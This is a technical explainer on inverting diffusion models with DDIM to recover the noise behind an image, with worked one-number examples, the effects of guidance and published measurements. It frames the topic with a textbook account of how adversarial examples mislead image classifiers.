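# Recovering the noise behind an image with a diffusion model, and its use in adversarial attacks

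## What is a diffusion model, and what is an adversarial example?

A diffusion model makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. To edit an existing photograph with such a model, one needs noise from which the model can rebuild that photograph. Inversion finds this noise by running the generating process backwards. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists editing, style transfer and restoration among the uses of inversion. It can also be used to make adversarial examples, which are images that mislead a classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "dog" or "lorry" to a picture. An attacker inverts a photograph, alters the resulting noise slightly and has the model turn it back into a picture that looks ordinary to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026)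 lists eighteen papers since 2023 that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers, though not all of them rely on inversion.

### Learning to remove noise

Training a diffusion model takes a large supply of noisy images, and those are easy to make from clean ones. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mix a clean image x_0 with noise ε by the formula

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

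The noise ε is a grid the same size as the image, with each value drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The index t counts noising steps, from 0 for the clean image to 1,000 in the experiments. The signal share ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises, so the image fades and the noise grows.

With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the signal share is about 0.90 at step 100, 0.08 at step 500 and 0.00004 at step 1,000. The image's weight in the mixture is the square root of this share, so at step 500 it is still 0.28, against 0.96 for the noise. At step 1,000 it is 0.006, and almost only noise is left.

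The formula gives the noisy image at any step without computing the steps before it, so training takes less computation. The training program picks an image, a step and new noise at random, uses the formula to mix the image with the noise, and gives the result and the step number to a neural network, which estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error ‖ε − ε(x_t, t)‖² small on average, where ε is the noise that was added and ε(x_t, t) is the network's estimate. One network, the noise predictor, handles every noise level.

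An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since one can solve the mixing formula for x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Applying this once to pure noise would be unreliable, because at step 1,000 the division by 0.006 magnifies any error in the noise estimate roughly 160 times. Generation therefore proceeds in many small updates, with a new estimate at each. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a refinement from coarse to fine, in which the rough structure appears before the details.

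### Random and deterministic generation

The method of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM after the title of their paper, generates an image in a series of steps. At each step, the program subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise from the current image, scales the result up slightly and, except at the last step, adds fresh random noise. Over 1,000 steps, the final image depends on the starting noise and on 999 further random draws.

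Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the fresh noise. Their method, DDIM, uses the same trained network. At each step it estimates the clean image x̂_0 as above and then mixes that estimate with the *predicted* noise again, at the next, slightly higher signal share:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε(x_t, t)

Nothing on the right-hand side is random, so DDIM always produces the same image from the same starting noise, given the same network and the same steps.

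This difference largely determines whether inversion is feasible. Under DDPM, one starting noise can lead to highly diverse images, as Song and colleagues point out, and a finished image carries no record of the random draws that went into it. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) conclude that nobody can uniquely identify the noise behind a DDPM image from the image alone. Under DDIM, a fixed calculation turns the starting noise into the image, so one can at least try to run that calculation in reverse. This guarantees that each noise leads to only one image, but different noises could still lead to the same image unless no two inputs to a step ever give the same output. Zeng and colleagues expect something close to this condition to hold but do not prove it.

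DDIM is also much faster. Training treats each noise level separately and doesn't fix the route between levels, so the generating program can skip most of them. Song and colleagues generated images in 20 to 100 steps that were comparable to those from 1,000 steps. When they started from the same noise and varied only the number of steps, most of the large features stayed the same, and in many cases the 20-step and 1,000-step images differed only in minor details. The starting noise therefore works as a code for what the picture shows, which is a large part of its appeal for changing pictures in a controlled way.

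### Latents, prompts and guidance

The models described so far add noise directly to the pixels, which takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time of the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. They observed that most of the information in a digital image describes detail people can barely perceive, but a pixel-based model still has to process all of it, so they compressed the image before adding noise.

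The compressor is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, one of several factors that Rombach and colleagues tried, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. Noising, noise prediction and step-by-step generation work as before, but on latents instead of pixels, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion, the family of openly available models that much of the attack literature uses, works this way. The compression loses a little accuracy because the decoder can only fill in plausible substitutes for what the encoder discards, so a photograph that passes through the autoencoder comes back slightly changed even if no noise was added.

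(The word has a second use that can confuse. Papers on inversion often write "initial latent" for the starting noise, and Zeng and colleagues do so for models that have no autoencoder at all.)

A text prompt is an input to the noise predictor. A language network converts the words into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers inside the noise predictor compute how much weight each word should have at each position in the picture. The noise estimate then also depends on the prompt c, so we can write it as ε(x, t, c).

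In practice the prompt's influence tends to be too weak, and guidance amplifies it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the condition (in their experiments a class label, in later models a text prompt) for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. During generation they run the network both ways at every step and combine the answers:

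(1 + w) · ε(x, t, c) − w · ε(x, t)

The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's effect, and w sets how much to exaggerate it. At w = 0, the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. As w grows, the images match the prompt more closely and resemble one another more. *Generative Models* (2026) instead uses a strength λ = 1 + w, so λ = 0 ignores the prompt and only values above 1 exaggerate its effect.

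### Adversarial examples

"Adversarial example" now usually means an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person still sees the same thing. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a classifier labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the classifier output that label. The changes they found were hardly visible. An attack is *targeted* if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, as they did, and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do.

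Random noise of the same size is far less effective. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount δ, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by δ · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifts that are invisible one by one can add up to a large change in the output, whereas random shifts mostly cancel.

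Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple classifier for the same method to work on them. The attacker computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by δ in the direction that increases the error. Later attacks repeat this step many times or apply it to something other than pixels, but most still use a gradient.

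Researchers usually constrain an attack by limiting the size of δ. A pixel-limited attack may change no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. In the best-known illustration by Goodfellow and colleagues, the limit was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Such a limit is easy to state, and anyone can check whether an attacker kept to it.

The largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of what people notice, however. Shifting a scan of a black letter on white paper sideways by one pixel turns some pixels along the letter's edges from black to white or from white to black, the largest change possible, yet a reader sees the same letter. A limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 would forbid that shift but allow an attacker to lay a blotchy pattern 8 levels deep over a clear blue sky, where people may well notice it. Szegedy and colleagues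 had already made the related observation that photographs of one object from different viewpoints show the same thing but are far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

Unrestricted attacks drop the limit and instead require the image to look natural. Attacks that use a diffusion model usually belong here, because denoising redraws the whole image and changes many pixels at once, most of them harmlessly. "Natural" has no exact definition, so researchers must ask human judges or use a numerical proxy. An attacker allowed to change more of the image should also find it easier to fool a classifier, so a high success rate means little without knowing how much the image changed.

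### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

To compute a gradient, the attacker needs access to the classifier's inner workings, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and see the answers, as is normal for a commercial service.

Black-box attacks are still possible because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fooled another with a different number of layers, or one trained on entirely separate data. An attacker can therefore build the example on a surrogate model that they can inspect, then send it to the real target. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this procedure. Alotaibi and Ahmed classify some attacks that rely on a surrogate as "grey-box", where many other papers would use "black-box".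 An attack that uses inversion also involves a third model, the diffusion model, and the attacker normally needs full access to that one too.

The basic score for an attack is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the classifier errs. This rate depends on which images count as attempts. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 100 photographs before an attack and 50 of the same 100 after it, including the original 20. The attack turned 30 of 80 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 37.5 per cent. Counting all 100 photographs would give a misleading 50 per cent, because it would include the 20 that were already mislabelled. Transfer is measured by the success rate on models other than the surrogate.

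Two further measures stand in for human judgement. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images, such as a photograph before and after an attack. Both are fed to a trained image-recognition network, and LPIPS measures how much the network's internal responses differ, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two *sets* of images by the average and spread of such responses. For both measures, a lower value means the images are more alike. FID cannot be used to tell whether a single picture looks tampered with, and its value depends on the comparison set. For example, the same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against images held back from training.

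LPIPS and FID also rely on neural networks of the kind that adversarial examples fool. Ho and Salimans raised a related concern about an older form of guidance, which steers image generation with a classifier's gradient and so closely resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier. They asked whether this method achieved good FID scores because its pictures were better or merely because they suited the network used to compute FID. The same doubt applies more strongly to images designed to mislead a recognition network, so a low LPIPS or FID is weaker evidence that they look natural than the judgement of people who have looked at them.

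## How does DDIM inversion turn an image back into noise?

A DDIM step uses a fixed formula to compute a slightly cleaner image from a noisier one. Reversing the step means solving that formula for the noisier image, but the formula includes the network's noise estimate for that same image, which can't be computed before the image is known. DDIM inversion therefore uses the estimate for the cleaner image and relies on the two estimates being nearly equal.

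### Solving the step for the noisier image

The algebra is shorter after a change of scale. Divide the noisy image x_t by the weight of the picture in it, and call the result y_t = x_t / √ᾱ_t. By the mixing formula, y_t is the clean picture at full strength plus noise multiplied by

s_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t

This noise ratio is 0 for a clean image and grows without limit as the signal share falls towards 0. On the new scale, the estimate of the clean image is y_t − s_t · ε(x_t, t). The DDIM step then adds the same predicted noise back at the lower ratio s_{t−1}, so the whole step is

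y_{t−1} = y_t − (s_t − s_{t−1}) · ε(x_t, t)

Song and colleagues give the step in an equivalent form in the DDIM paper. Moving the last term to the other side gives the exact reverse step:

y_t = y_{t−1} + (s_t − s_{t−1}) · ε(x_t, t)

The unknown x_t now appears on both sides, and on the right it sits inside a large neural network, where no algebra can get it out. DDIM inversion therefore replaces ε(x_t, t) with ε(x_{t−1}, t). Back on the original scale, the update is

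x_t ≈ √(ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + (√(1−ᾱ_t) − √(ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}) · √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})) · ε(x_{t−1}, t)

The first term fades the picture a little and the second adds noise. The added noise is the network's own estimate rather than random noise, so denoising can later remove roughly what inversion put in. If we instead mixed the photograph with random noise until almost nothing of it was left, denoising would generally produce a different picture.

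The full procedure is:

1. Take the photograph (or its latent, if the model works on latents) as x_0. Choose a sequence of noise levels, often 50 of them, and a prompt, which is usually a short description of the photograph or left empty.
2. Give the noise predictor the current image together with the number of the next, noisier level.
3. Put the resulting estimate into the update formula to get the image at that level.
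4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the signal share is close to 0. The last image is the recovered noise.

Inversion needs no training, and each step takes one run of the network, so it takes about as much computation as generating an image with the same number of steps. Running DDIM from the recovered noise then produces a reconstruction of the original image.

Song and colleagues proposed reversing the generating process in this way and tried it on 32 by 32 pixel images. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wrote out the update explicitly and applied it to 256 by 256 pixel photographs, using the recovered noises to blend one photograph into another. They got reasonable reconstructions with 250 steps, but reversing all 250 left some noisy artefacts, and stopping after 249 gave much better results.

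Papers differ on which step number to give the network along with the cleaner image in this substitution. *SimInversion* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of the noisier level, as above. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of the cleaner level, so that the step number matches the image. The two versions are nearly the same when the steps are small, but they can differ considerably at the first step, where the input is a photograph with no noise.

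How good is the substitution? Qian and colleagues show that the gap between the two noise estimates is at most proportional to the distance between x_{t−1} and x_t, provided that the network's output doesn't change too fast as its input changes. A small step therefore makes a small error. But the errors add up. Applying the update repeatedly, starting from the photograph, gives

y_T = x_0 + sum over all steps of (s_t − s_{t−1}) · (noise estimate at that step)

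An error in any one estimate stays in this sum and also shifts the network's input for every later estimate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) expand the update similarly in *EasyInv* and call the gap between the two noise estimates the primary source of reconstruction error.

### An example with single numbers

The effect is easiest to see when the "images" are single numbers. Suppose they come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and that one large step joins the clean level, ᾱ = 1, to the level ᾱ = 0.8. No network is needed here, because the best possible noise estimate has a simple formula. A noisy number x has variance 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4, the noise in it has weight √0.2 = 0.447, and the ideal predictor is

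ε = (0.447 / 0.4) · x = 1.118x

The DDIM step from the noisy level to the clean one is then

x_0 = (x − 0.447 · 1.118x) / 0.894 = 0.559x

where 0.894 is √0.8. Now take x_0 = 1 and look for the noisy number that leads to it. The exact answer is 1 / 0.559 = 1.789.

DDIM inversion doesn't have the value 1.789, so it evaluates the noise predictor at 1 instead and gets 1.118. The resulting noisy number is 0.894 · 1 + 0.447 · 1.118 = 1.394. At 1.789, the predictor would have given 1.118 · 1.789 = 2.000, so inversion has added little more than half the noise it should have. Denoising 1.394 gives 0.559 · 1.394 = 0.780, so the round trip has lost 22 per cent of the original number even though the noise predictor was perfect.

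The version that labels the input with the cleaner level does worse here. At ᾱ = 1 the ideal noise estimate is zero, since a clean number contains no noise. Inversion therefore only shrinks the number to 0.894, and denoising returns 0.5.

### The continuous view

A step this large is unrealistic, and the remedy is to take many small ones. If the steps become infinitely small, the DDIM formula turns into a differential equation:

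dy/ds = ε(x, t)

As the noise ratio s rises, the rescaled image y changes at a rate equal to the predicted noise. We can solve this equation with s decreasing to turn noise into an image, or with s increasing to turn an image into noise. In the limit of infinitely small steps, substituting the cleaner image for the noisier one is no longer an approximation, because the two images in each step become identical.

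A different group arrived at the same kind of equation from another direction. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, started from noising as a continuous random process, in which an image drifts and receives fresh noise at every moment. (The first author is Yang Song; Jiaming Song is the first author of the DDIM paper.) They showed that every such process has a deterministic counterpart, which they named the probability-flow equation:

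dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² · ∇ log p_t(x)] dt

Here f is the drift, g sets how fast noise comes in, and p_t is the probability density of noisy images at time t. The gradient ∇ log p_t(x), called the score, points in the direction that makes a noisy image more probable fastest. A single image takes a different path under this equation than under the random process, but both would give a huge collection of images the same distribution at every noise level.

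The trained noise predictor already supplies the score, which is approximately −ε(x, t) / √(1−ᾱ_t). For the noising process of a DDPM, the drift is −½β(t)x and g(t)² is β(t), where β(t) is the rate at which noise comes in. The equation becomes

dx/dt = −½ β(t) · (x − ε(x, t) / √(1−ᾱ_t))

A change of variables turns this into dy/ds = ε(x, t). Two groups developed the DDIM and probability-flow equations at the same time, and the DDIM paper includes a proof that its equation is a special case of the probability-flow equation.

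In the continuous view, each image has exactly one noise if the right-hand side of the differential equation varies smoothly enough, because two paths of the equation then can't meet. Yang Song and colleagues add that with a perfectly trained model, the training data would determine which noise this is, because the noising process has no trainable parts and the distribution of the data fixes the score. Two networks trained separately on the same data would then encode a photograph as the same noise. Both results are about the exact equation with ideal training, and a program that takes 50 steps with a real network only approximates them.

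In the one-number example, the equation has an exact solution. The values have a standard deviation of 0.5 without noise and √0.4 ≈ 0.632 at ᾱ = 0.8. The solution keeps each value the same number of standard deviations from the mean. The value 1 starts two standard deviations from the mean, so it moves to 2 · √0.4 ≈ 1.265.

Neither of the earlier values, 1.789 and 1.394, is close to this, because DDIM follows the equation by Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation numerically. Euler's method computes the rate of change at the start of a step and moves in a straight line until the end of it. *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi, 2026) explains why reversing a step this way doesn't lead back to where it started. Generation computes the rate at the noisy end of the step, whereas inversion computes it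 at the clean end. If the path curves, the two rates differ, so the straight lines don't coincide.

Dividing the step into equal smaller steps in s brings the values together:

| Number of steps | Noisy value that denoises to exactly 1 | Noisy value from DDIM inversion | What that value denoises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.789 | 1.394 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 1.491 | 1.371 | 0.920 |
| 10 | 1.306 | 1.292 | 0.989 |
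| no limit | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1 |

The second column changes too, so the "right" noise for an image depends on how many steps the generator will take. Someone who inverts a photograph in 50 steps should normally also generate in 50 steps.

A small Euler step of size h misses the true path by an amount roughly proportional to h² and to how sharply the path curves. Halving the step size quarters the error of each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error falls by about half. Real models follow the same trend. Using the same number of steps in both directions, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.014 at 10 steps and 0.0001 at 1,000, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

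Using more steps takes longer because each one runs the network again. Much recent work on diffusion models tries to generate images in just a few steps. *BiFM* (2026), which trains a model to run in both directions, describes DDIM inversion as unreliable in that setting because successive noise predictions differ too much. Newer designs do not remove the problem. Rectified-flow models predict a velocity, which is the direction and speed of travel between noise and image, instead of the noise. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) describes the standard way to invert them, which still takes Euler steps and evaluates the network at the cleaner end of each.

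### What guidance does to inversion

With guidance at strength λ = 1 + w, where λ = 1 means no amplification, the noise estimate becomes

λ · ε(x, t, c) − (λ − 1) · ε(x, t)

One can invert with this estimate in place of the plain one, and *CFG++* (2024) writes out the algorithm. But the substitution now affects both parts. Let d_c be the change in the estimate with the prompt when the cleaner image replaces the noisier one, and d the change in the estimate without it. The error in the guided estimate is then

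λ · d_c − (λ − 1) · d = d_c + (λ − 1) · (d_c − d)

The two changes usually differ, because the prompt alters how the network responds to its input, and guidance multiplies the difference. If they were identical, guidance would have no effect on the error. Qian and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of the error, which at a common setting of λ = 7.5 is 7.5 times the size of d_c plus 6.5 times the size of d. The error reaches this limit only if the two changes point in opposite directions. The limit keeps rising as λ increases above 1, and Qian and colleagues conclude that 0 or 1 is the safest choice.

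Suppose a prompt in the one-number example reduces the data's variance from 0.25 to 0.125 and leaves the mean at 0. If we again use a single large step, inverting the number 1 and denoising the result returns 0.582 at λ = 1, but only 0.322 with λ = 2 in both directions.

For this reason, people often invert with weak guidance or none. *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023) notes that accumulated error harms the reconstruction when λ is above 1, and that the editing method in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts with an inversion at λ = 1. Researchers studying other questions also reduce guidance to limit its errors. *There and Back Again* (2024), which studies how recovered noise differs from random noise, fixes λ at 1 for its main experiments and suggests that higher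 values may amplify the error until the recovered noise is useless for reconstruction. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) likewise inverts photographs in 50 steps without guidance.

Dhariwal and Nichol saw the effect early with classifier guidance, the older form. Their reconstructions were almost perfect without guidance and only roughly similar at a strength of 2.5. They attributed the near-perfect reconstructions to the wide variety of images the unguided model can produce. This suggests that, besides magnifying error, guidance hurts reconstruction by narrowing what a model tends to generate, so an ordinary photograph may fall outside that range.

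Inverting with weak guidance causes another problem if the later generation needs strong guidance, as edits usually do for the new prompt to take effect. Inversion and generation then follow different differential equations, so taking more steps cannot remove all of the error. In the one-number example, inverting at λ = 1 and denoising at λ = 2 returns 0.291 with one step, slightly worse than using λ = 2 for both. With more, smaller steps, the result approaches 0.816, whereas with matching guidance it approaches 1.

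Qian and colleagues tested the mismatch on 700 images with Stable Diffusion. The editing method they used generates two pictures from the recovered noise: a copy of the original and an edited version that reuses structure from the copy. The usual set-up uses λ = 1 for inversion and 7.5 for both pictures. When they lowered the copy's guidance to 1 and left the edited version at 7.5, the LPIPS between the original and edited backgrounds fell from 0.209 to 0.074. Using 0.5 for both the inversion and the copy lowered it to 0.070. The edited pictures matched their new prompts about as well as before. These figures measure edited images, so they are indirect evidence about inversion.

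Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*. They generated images at λ = 7, so they knew the starting noise, and then tried to recover it. Inverting at 1 and generating again at 7 gave a far larger reconstruction error than using 7 both ways, and the recovered noise was further from the true noise. Low guidance in both directions is still the safer choice for plain DDIM inversion of a photograph when the aim is to get the same picture back, because their experiment differed in two ways. Their method repeats each step to refine the noise estimate, which removes much of the error that strong guidance would otherwise magnify. Their images were also generated with strong guidance, unlike a photograph.

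Even with matched guidance and refined estimates, reconstruction quality varied enormously from image to image. Zeng and colleagues tried 700 prompts with ten starting noises each and measured how strongly guidance pushed each generation away from the path it would have taken without a prompt. Prompts with a stronger push tended to reconstruct worse, with a correlation of −0.69. The subject also mattered. Pictures of squirrels nearly always failed, whatever the setting, while pictures of dogs were reconstructed much better on average. But the strength of the push can't fully explain the variation. For the prompt "a plant against a wall", two starting noises led to almost exactly the same total push, yet the typical pixel error was about 95 brightness levels out of 255 for one and less than a fifth of a level for the other.

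## Is the recovered noise the noise the image came from?

Inversion can aim to find noise from which the model rebuilds the image, or to find the starting noise, the particular random grid from which a model generated the image. Definitions often combine these goals. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe inversion as recovering the initial noise that corresponds to an image, and then expect that noise to rebuild the image closely.

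A camera photograph has no starting noise because no model generated it, so the only test of inversion is whether the model can turn the result back into the same picture. To test whether inversion recovers starting noise, researchers have to use generated images. They draw random noise, generate an image from it, invert the image and compare the result with the noise they drew.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the recovered noise is the noise the image came from. DDPM, the random way of generating, is the extreme case. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, 2024) points out that a DDPM run uses many grids of noise, each as large as the image, so infinitely many noise sequences rebuild the same image perfectly. DDIM uses only one grid, but images that look alike can still have very different noises. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SSI-DM*, inverted an image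 several times, first adding a little fresh random noise each time. The recovered noises were nearly orthogonal, as independent random grids would be, yet they all rebuilt almost the same image.

### Traces of the picture in the noise

Even for a photograph, one can check whether the recovered noise looks random. A diffusion model normally starts from random noise, so noise with a visible pattern may rebuild the photograph but give poor results once someone alters it.

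*There and Back Again*, by Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, measures such patterns in seven models. Four work on pixels: three sizes of ADM, which generates images without a prompt, and DeepFloyd IF, which takes text prompts. The other three work on latents: LDM, trained on faces; DiT, which generates images from class names; and Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers generated images in 100 DDIM steps without amplified guidance, then inverted them in 100 steps.

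They then divided each noise grid into patches of 8 by 8 positions, measured how strongly the values at different positions rise and fall together, and averaged the 20 strongest correlations. Truly random noise scores about 0.04 rather than 0 because the measure averages only the largest of many chance correlations. The errors in the table are average absolute differences between the recovered noise and the starting noise. A grid of zeros would have an error of about 0.8.

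| Model | Correlation in recovered noise | Error in smooth areas | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.382 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| ADM, 64 by 64 pixels | 0.126 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ADM, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.161 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.498 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| LDM (faces) | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| DiT | 0.103 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.155 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

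DeepFloyd IF did worst, with a correlation of 0.498 compared with 0.039 for random noise, and the outlines of objects are visible in its recovered noise. The face model's recovered noise is almost indistinguishable from random noise on this measure. Staniszewski and colleagues attribute this to the model's training pictures, which are centred faces, usually on uniform backgrounds, but they did not test that explanation.

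In all seven models, the error was larger in smooth areas such as sky, sea or a plain wall. The researchers counted a pixel as smooth if it differed from its neighbours by less than a small threshold in every colour channel. Even in the face model, the error was about four times as large in smooth areas as elsewhere. The recovered values also varied less in smooth areas. For DeepFloyd IF, their standard deviation was 0.46 there and 0.72 elsewhere, whereas random noise has a standard deviation of 1. The comparison between areas is more reliable than the comparison with 1, because the face model's reported standard deviation of 0.59 outside smooth areas is hard to reconcile with its average error of only 0.03.

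More steps weaken the patterns but don't remove them. With 1,000 steps, the correlation for DeepFloyd IF was still 0.249. FLUX.1, a newer model that uses rectified flow, had the same problem at 50 steps, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.14 for random noise.

To find out where the error arises, Staniszewski and colleagues generated 4,000 images in 50 steps and saved every intermediate image. They then tested each inversion step separately, starting from the correct saved image so that earlier errors couldn't affect the result. The first five inversion steps produced about 60 per cent of the error in smooth areas for both DiT and the 64-pixel ADM. Outside smooth areas, they produced 45 per cent for DiT and 55 per cent for ADM.

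### Why low variation causes trouble

The one-number example can illustrate this, although its single step is far larger than a real one. Here the numbers have a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, to represent the slight differences between neighbouring pixels in a clear sky.

At a signal share of 0.8, the noisy number has variance 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.208. The ideal noise estimate is therefore (0.4472 / 0.208) · x = 2.150x, and the DDIM step to the clean level is

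x_0 = (x − 0.4472 · 2.150x) / 0.8944 = 0.043x

Denoising divides every number by about 23, so exact inversion turns 1 into 23.3. DDIM inversion evaluates the noise predictor at 1 instead of 23.3 and gets 0.8944 + 0.4472 · 2.150 = 1.86, which is 8 per cent of the right value. With the original variance of 0.25, its result was 78 per cent of the right value.

The number 1 is an extreme value for such a narrow curve, but every formula in the example is proportional to its input, so the relative error is the same for a typical value such as 0.1. Naive inversion also leaves the results too close to zero. It raises the standard deviation of numbers drawn from this curve from 0.1 to only 0.186, whereas mixing them with random noise at this level raises it to √0.208 = 0.456. The noise recovered from images likewise varies too little in smooth areas.

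Min and colleagues give a more general explanation. Natural images occupy a very thin region of the space of all possible pixel grids. The score, which points towards more probable images, grows in inverse proportion to the noise level as that level falls towards 0. A real network approximates the score poorly at low noise levels, where inversion begins, and its errors are magnified. The score's growth also undermines the smoothness condition that guarantees each image has only one corresponding noise.

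### Replacing the first steps

Since the first inversion steps introduce most of the error, Staniszewski and colleagues propose skipping them. They mix the image with fresh random noise up to a chosen level, using the ordinary noising formula, then run DDIM inversion from there. Random noise has the right amount of variation by construction. The skipped steps also correspond to the end of generation, when the picture's content has already formed and the model is mostly cleaning it up, so inverting them inexactly should do little harm.

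They tested this on 10,000 generated images per model, replacing the first two of 50 steps. For DeepFloyd IF, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.05, the level of random noise, while the average reconstruction error stayed at 0.07. For DiT, the correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.04, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.05 to 0.07. LPIPS, an error measure closer to what people notice, suggests that DiT's reconstructions worsened more than this. In a separate breakdown, it rose from 0.063 to 0.125 with two steps replaced, and to 0.280 with ten.

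The benefit of replacing steps appears when someone edits the image. The researchers generated pictures from one prompt, inverted them to recover the noise, and used that noise to generate new pictures from a different prompt. With DeepFloyd IF, the new pictures matched the new prompt less well when they came from recovered noise (a score of 0.614) than from the true starting noise (0.649). Replacing two steps brought the score back to 0.649.

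Whether substituting random noise improves reconstructions depends on guidance. On Stable Diffusion XL without amplified guidance, the replacement made reconstructions worse, raising LPIPS from 0.100 to 0.137. At a guidance strength of 3 in both directions, it made them better, lowering LPIPS from 0.390 to 0.267, because plain inversion performs so poorly at that strength.

Min and colleagues developed a very similar method and reported larger gains. They inverted 300 bedroom photographs with a pixel model in 500 steps. Plain DDIM inversion gave a poor LPIPS of 0.606, and adding a little noise first reduced it to 0.135. On 300 varied photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, LPIPS fell from 0.398 to 0.050. The method also made the recovered noise more random in these tests. The gains may be larger because Min and colleagues used real photographs, whereas the tests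 on DeepFloyd IF and DiT used images those models had generated. But the models also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

Adding too little noise first leaves the errors of the first steps in place, while adding too much makes the model rebuild a realistic picture that is less like the original. Min and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the reconstruction error that is proportional to the amount of added noise.

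Neither method identifies the starting noise. Two runs with different random draws return two different noises for the same image, and at most one of them could be the noise the image came from. Staniszewski and colleagues use this variation to produce several different edits of one photograph.

### Perfect rebuilding from the wrong noise

Zeng and colleagues tested the two goals separately in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. They used three pixel models without prompts, trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), bedrooms and churches. For each model, they drew starting noises, generated images from them, and inverted the images with several methods in 50 steps.

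They measured the mean squared error between the recovered noise and the starting noise. Because each noise value has variance 1, a grid of zeros would have an error of about 1, and a fresh sample of noise would have an error of about 2.

On faces, DDIM inversion had a noise error of 0.795 and a reconstruction error of 0.029. ReNoise, which refines each inversion step by repeating it, reduced the reconstruction error to 0.00002, so its pictures were practically identical to the originals. But its noise error was 0.879, which is worse than DDIM inversion's and not much better than a blank grid's.

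Zeng and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, but their own figures show it only for faces. On bedrooms and churches, ReNoise came much closer to the starting noise than DDIM inversion did:

| Method | Noise error: faces | Bedrooms | Churches | Self-interpolation error: faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.795 | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.450 | 0.369 | 0.401 |
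| ReNoise | 0.879 | 0.151 | 0.380 | 1.302 | 0.118 | 0.334 |
| Hybrid method | 0.239 | 0.092 | 0.244 | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.182 |

The self-interpolation test asks what lies between the two noises. It takes the starting noise x and the recovered noise x̂, finds the point halfway between them, generates an image from that point and compares it with the original. If the two noises are nearly the same, the halfway image should be too. A plain average won't do, because averaging two unrelated noises halves their variance and gives the model weaker noise than it expects. The test therefore moves along an arc instead of a straight line. The halfway point is

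(x + x̂) / (2 · cos(θ/2))

where θ is the angle between the two noises.

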